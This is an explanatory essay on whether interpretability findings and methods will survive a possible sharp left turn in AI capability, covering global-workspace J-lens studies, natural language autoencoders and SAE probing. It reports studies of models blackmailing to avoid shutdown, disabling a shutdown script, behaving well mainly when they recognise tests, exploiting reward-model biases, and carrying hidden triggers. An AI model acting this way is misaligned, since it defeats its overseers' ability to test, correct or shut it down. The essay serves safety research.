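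A commenter objected that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one should also work on the next. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is a separate kind of progress. He argued that language models had improved over the previous six months only because people gave them more layers, new data and new training setups, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and no outside help. He concluded that nobody can settle the dispute by observing today's models, since they haven't begun the turn.

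If the human brain is a guide, this turn might leave earlier findings incomplete rather than wrong. But if an AI kept changing its own knowledge, researchers who had checked a probe before release couldn't assume that it still worked a month later. For a similar reason, Byrnes doubts that testing before deployment can give high confidence. He sees more potential in supervising a model as it runs, including with interpretability tools.

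How relevant today's evidence is also depends on how the ability arrives. Byrnes leaves open whether it will take a major new algorithm or a smaller change in training, like the one that produced the first reasoning models. A new algorithm might mean training a different kind of network from scratch, and few specific findings would survive that. After a smaller change, the evidence on post-training would be directly relevant, and it suggests that new behaviour often relies on existing representations. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. That would give researchers time to retest their findings, though he expects people to waste it.

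### The record since 2022

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length. That increase is about eight doublings in the three years between GPT-4's release and the Mythos evaluation, or one roughly every four and a half months.

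That is a lot of growth without an obvious sharp left turn. But Byrnes's reply to the commenter applies to all eight doublings, because each came from new models that people had trained. METR's figures compare what successive models can do, so they don't measure how far a system can get by learning on its own.

Mathematics is a harder test for Byrnes's argument because it's his main example. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

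The results with Lean proofs show that AI can extend mathematics where a program can check its work, which Byrnes had already allowed for. The results without Lean proofs are a better test of discernment. If nearly all of them are correct, it will be hard to argue that AI needs outside help to judge mathematical ideas. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model had learned anything permanent from writing them.

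Agents seem to do less well at research without a clear right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but poor judgment about which results are convincing is the weakness we would expect from Byrnes's account.

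Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. But it found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. Byrnes had suggested that before the transition, people could plan for AI tools to make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but not ten times as productive. He offered the 50% only as an illustration, and Anthropic's finding about its research pace isn't specific to alignment research, but the finding fits his view that the loop of autonomous learning hasn't taken off.

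Byrnes's claim that models can't accumulate what they learn has held up less well. When a harness saves an AI's notes, a later instance can correct or delete entries that turned out to be wrong. Parts of what Byrnes described now exist, mostly where something outside the model can check its work. This doesn't show that a system would keep improving for months on its own, because its notes might fill up with errors or grow too long to use.

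### A workspace for silent reasoning

Researchers can also look for missing kinds of thinking by studying a model's internals. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something in Claude models that resembles conscious access in people. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces much of the paper's inspiration to a version of this theory by Jean-Pierre Changeux, Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene, who also led the reading study discussed earlier.

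People can usually put such information into words, so the researchers searched for representations that a model is in a position to talk about. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the effect of a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ on $h_{\text{final},t'}$, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the weights that produce the model's token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one unusual context.

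The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

The main causal test swaps one concept for another inside the model. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

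The same representation can serve several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and they failed mostly when the original concept was weakly present in the J-space.

Other tasks seem to bypass the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a wide enough range of layers, cut accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

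These experiments are good evidence that Claude uses a small set of shared representations to reason silently. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside reviewer, accepts that models have a "cognitive space" that works as a kind of working memory and describes the lens as useful but limited.

The comparison with human consciousness is more doubtful. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow and Qian, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across tokens and have similar effects in different contexts. Ostrow and Qian could predict the lens's response even in a toy transformer and in a Bayes filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from observations. A strong lens reading therefore doesn't by itself show anything like human thought, and the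 swap and removal experiments matter more.

Neither Soares nor Byrnes claimed that a workspace is what AI lacks, so finding one doesn't refute them. Global workspace theory is about conscious access, not what separates humans from chimpanzees. A workspace also doesn't let a model keep what it learned in a conversation once the conversation ends. But the J-space provides some evidence of discernment. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it contains "ERROR" when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out.

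Most of Gurnee and colleagues' results come from the 4.5 generation of models, and they didn't trace the workspace across generations. They did run some experiments on Opus 4.6. In one, removing J-space contents made the model's descriptions of experience more mechanical, as it had in Opus 4.5. This suggests that the J-space plays a similar role in both, but the researchers fit a new lens to each model and don't report whether directions found in one model work in the other. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, has since added lenses for 10 more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. According to the site, swaps in the smaller models can easily be too strong.

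Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is more informative about whether findings carry over. Both models had a J-space, but its contents differed. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone, the post-trained model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's J-space contained "pain" and "feels". A researcher who had studied only the base model would have been right that the J-space exists but wrong about what it would contain after post-training.

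Nobody knows when the J-space forms in pretraining, or whether it forms abruptly. Researchers could find out by fitting the lens to successive checkpoints, as Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads. This would show whether a structure for flexible reasoning can appear suddenly, and whether earlier circuits survive when it does.

Another weakness of the lens is that it can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden text meant to manipulate a model) shows up as two separate words. An extension of the method handles phrases, but someone has to supply them. If an AI formed a concept that people had never named, which is the case that worries Soares most, the lens might show a scatter of loosely related words, or nothing recognisable.

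### What would count as evidence?

Soares raised the objection that his view might be unfalsifiable and named in advance some evidence he wouldn't count. If a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he thinks that is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He expects AI systems to keep improving on such measures before the turn and to give people a false sense of security.

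One J-space experiment partly supports this warning. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after they removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional". Some of its good behaviour evidently depended on recognising the test. However, they discovered this with an interpretability tool, so the experiment doesn't show such tools failing.

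Soares said a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. He could also imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't name any and only hoped he would recognize them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He conceded that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it's too late.

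Nobody can therefore say whether AI has passed one of Soares's thresholds. In 2022, a sceptic might reasonably have proposed a threshold such as solving nearly all of a set like FrontierMath Tier 4, or completing tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Models have now done the first and, by METR's measure, manage the second about half the time. But it would be unfair to hold Soares to thresholds that other people chose afterwards.

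His posts don't give a forecast for particular years either, but the arguments on each side imply some expectations for 2022 to 2026:

| Question | If a turn is still to come | If change is continuous | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do old findings hold on new models? | Yes, until the turn | Yes | Mostly |
| Do new models become much more capable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do gains depend on people training new models? | Yes, until the turn | Yes, but less over time | Yes, with AI doing more of the work |
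| Do partial forms of the missing ability appear first? | Not necessarily | Yes | Arguably, in mathematics and coding |

The first two rows don't help us decide between the sides, because both sides expected the same thing. The last two are weak evidence for continuity, but the gradual transition Byrnes expects would look similar at the start.

The lack of a turn so far is still some evidence against the argument, and its strength depends on when supporters expected a turn. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 60% chance that AI would eventually take a sharp left turn, and a 50% chance that such a turn, if it came, would come before models could do two-day tasks. If models reach that point without a turn, her 60% should fall to 43%. If she had put the chance of such an early turn at only 10%, it should fall to 57%. Saying that today's models are nowhere near the turn therefore protects the argument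 from this evidence only for someone who already thought an early turn was unlikely.

Researchers could test Byrnes's version more directly by giving a group of AI agents a fixed collection of data in a field with no automatic checker, letting them revise shared notes or their own weights for several months, and having experts judge the work without knowing when the agents produced it. If the work stopped improving, that would support the claim that today's systems lack autonomous learning. If it kept improving, the researchers could rerun their original probes and steering experiments every week to see whether earlier findings still held after the kind of learning the argument is about.

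## Should research bet on lasting methods or lasting findings?

Interpretability researchers have limited time between one model and the next. If most findings become obsolete when a new model arrives, researchers should spend that time on methods they can rerun on any model. If findings last, researchers should build a catalogue of directions, circuits and their effects, because each entry could save work for years.

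In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (June 2022), Wentworth argued that companies have little financial reason to invest in most interpretability knowledge because it loses its value when a new kind of system takes over. He contrasted this with physics, where engineers reuse a single law in millions of settings, though he thought some interpretability tools and principles also last.

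He has also set out what tools would need to do to help with a sharp left turn. They would have to keep working when architectures or training methods change, and when the AI's concepts change while it runs, without much new investment each time. They would also have to connect the structures they find to things people understand, and guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypasses those structures.

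### Theorems about any capable system

Wentworth hopes to get such tools from selection theorems, which he introduced in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem describes the kind of agent that a process such as evolution or training will favour across a broad range of environments. Coherence theorems are an example. Suppose an agent will pay a dollar to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three dollars less. Under the theorems' assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losing strategies behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

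A reader who reviewed the post compared selection theorems to a limit in computer science. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, and comparing two items at best halves the number of orders still possible. Any program that sorts them by comparing pairs therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. A selection theorem could similarly apply to an AI whose design nobody has thought of yet.

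Coherence theorems describe only behaviour. An agent can act as if it maximized expected utility without any component that stores utilities, so a researcher wouldn't know what to look for in its activations. *General agents contain world models* (2025) comes somewhat closer to describing internals. It proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that this model can in principle be recovered from the agent's choices.

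That finding will hold for every future system that meets its assumptions. One of them is that the agent can observe its environment completely, which a chatbot talking to a stranger can't. The proof also doesn't show where in a network the world model is. In 2022 Wentworth conceded that selection theorems were still far from providing usable interpretability tools, because researchers didn't yet have the theorems they needed. He suggested looking for structures in trained networks and testing how they depend on the environment, to help work out what to prove. Even this general approach would therefore draw on findings about particular models.

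### A method that starts again with each model

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate a model's activations into ordinary text, and researchers normally train a new one for each model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs that Anthropic built for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

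An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 has written. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor get closer to the original vector. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

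$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 1 between the original activations and their mean, and 0.3 between the original and rebuilt activations, the FVE is 0.7. Training on summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

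A description with a high FVE may still be false, or may not mean what it seems to mean. The two parts could develop a code in which, for example, a misplaced comma stood for "Russian". To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

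They also used five tests where they had a good idea of what the activations should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes not by much. In a classification test, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. But the descriptions made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and training didn't reduce these much. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens.

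### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

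In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also showed this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

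NLAs also revealed signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the NLA description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this standard, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met it, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

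The exact percentages mean little, because a response needs only one positive description out of 50 to count as test-aware. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, about 5% of responses would be counted by mistake. The NLA can also miss obvious awareness, since on a blackmail test it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also retested Jack Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Haiku 3.5 plans a rhyme before it writes the line. In Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time. The finding therefore held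 in a much more capable model. But replacing the activation outright changed the rhyme consistently only in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers knew from the earlier study which layer to use.

### What a refitted method still assumes

An NLA relies on people being able to describe the model's concepts in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability techniques can detect it. They don't think this has limited their audits so far, but those audits involved things people can easily describe, such as a user's native language.

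An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the missing part could be important. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space typically accounted for less than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, so a description could in principle omit it entirely and still score well.

Someone also has to be able to check the descriptions. In the language and calculator cases, the researchers had the training data and a second interpretability method to check against. They couldn't directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they checked whether the NLA's readings changed as expected when they made tests more or less obvious. If a future model reasoned about something its developers didn't understand, they might not know what changes to expect.

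The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it is open to Soares's objection that a strong decoder must itself be trusted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest it may be honest even if the model isn't, because training rewards it for conveying what is in the activation. That hope is reasonable, but the reward would hardly change if the verbalizer left out a deceptive thought that made up a tiny part of the activation.

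Refitting can also depend on earlier findings. In another experiment, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit biases it believed were in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the agent could find this cause without seeing the training data. But the researchers had trained that NLA near the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for such biases. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but never mentioned the general idea behind them.

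### Methods expire too

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations the SAE had rebuilt, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

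Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simpler methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as detecting poor-quality data. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations may not indicate how useful it is. The same may be true of NLAs, since they are also trained to rebuild activations accurately.

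Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce results Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features on similar subjects. Their results may partly reflect the quality of the public SAEs, but an outside researcher would face the same limits.

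None of these studies shows that a more capable model made SAEs obsolete. Confidence in SAEs fell because researchers compared them with simple alternatives on the same models. Smith and colleagues made further SAE research a lower priority but still found SAEs useful for exploration. For instance, they used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell the prompts apart.

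Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's longer account, recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate had fallen to 0% on existing tests, partly because it recognised them. Subtracting a simple steering vector for test awareness raised the rate to about 8%, and SAEs did no better. Anthropic later built vectors for the same purpose in Opus 4.6, so this basic method has already worked on two successive models.

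Nanda's team also argues that insights about today's models are mostly useful as evidence of which methods work, since few of those insights will apply directly to future systems. This is in effect a bet on methods, though the team admits that much of the field's work transfers poorly. One critic replied that asking how research will be useful within ten years discourages major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of theirs. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

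Simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, can also become obsolete. Nanda's team used this method to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority, and the model always complied once the prompt made this clear. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

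Nanda doesn't expect interpretability alone to detect deception reliably in superintelligent systems. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but they can't easily prove there is none, and they don't know whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. He is equally doubtful about methods that only observe behaviour and recommends combining several imperfect checks that tend to miss different things.

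### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can show when each bet pays off. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that finding a concept in a new model from scratch takes $R = 100$ hours, while translating an old finding and testing it takes $T = 10$. If the finding has a probability $s$ of surviving one model generation, researchers who always try translation first can expect to spend

$$T+(1-s)R$$

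hours. With $s = 0.8$, that is 30 hours instead of 100. Translation saves time on average whenever $s$ is above $T/R$, here 10%, so even findings that usually expire can be worth keeping. Refusal is an exception because 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to find the direction again, so $R$ is about as small as $T$.

Now suppose a general method takes 1,000 hours to refit to each new model, and then 10 hours per concept. Whether it is cheaper than a catalogue depends on how many concepts the researchers need to follow:

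| Chance that a finding survives | Catalogue cost per concept | Method is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 hours | 200 concepts |
| 80% | 30 hours | 50 concepts |
| 50% | 60 hours | 20 concepts |

These figures assume the method always works. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance of failing on the new model, and that researchers find this out only after refitting it. For 100 concepts with $s = 0.8$, using the catalogue alone would take 3,000 hours on average. Using the method and starting from scratch if it failed would take 3,800, while using the method with the catalogue as a backup would take 2,400.

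That advantage disappears if one large reorganization would break both the method and the findings. If the method and every finding in the catalogue failed on the same 20% of new models, using both would take 4,000 hours on average, compared with 3,000 for the catalogue alone. The method would work only on models where the old findings still held, so refitting it would add hours without saving any work. A method is most valuable if it keeps working when the findings no longer hold, and no model has yet changed enough to test whether NLAs would.

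Total hours also leave out how soon the first answer arrives. In this example, researchers could check an old deception probe in 10 hours but would wait 1,000 hours for the method's first result. Real delays can be shorter. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, after the initial training on summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that an NLA often works on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they haven't studied this carefully. If a model changed every few hours, a catalogue would still be quicker, provided its entries still held. But it has no entry for a concept that earlier models lacked, so researchers would need a method that can find things they didn't know to look for.
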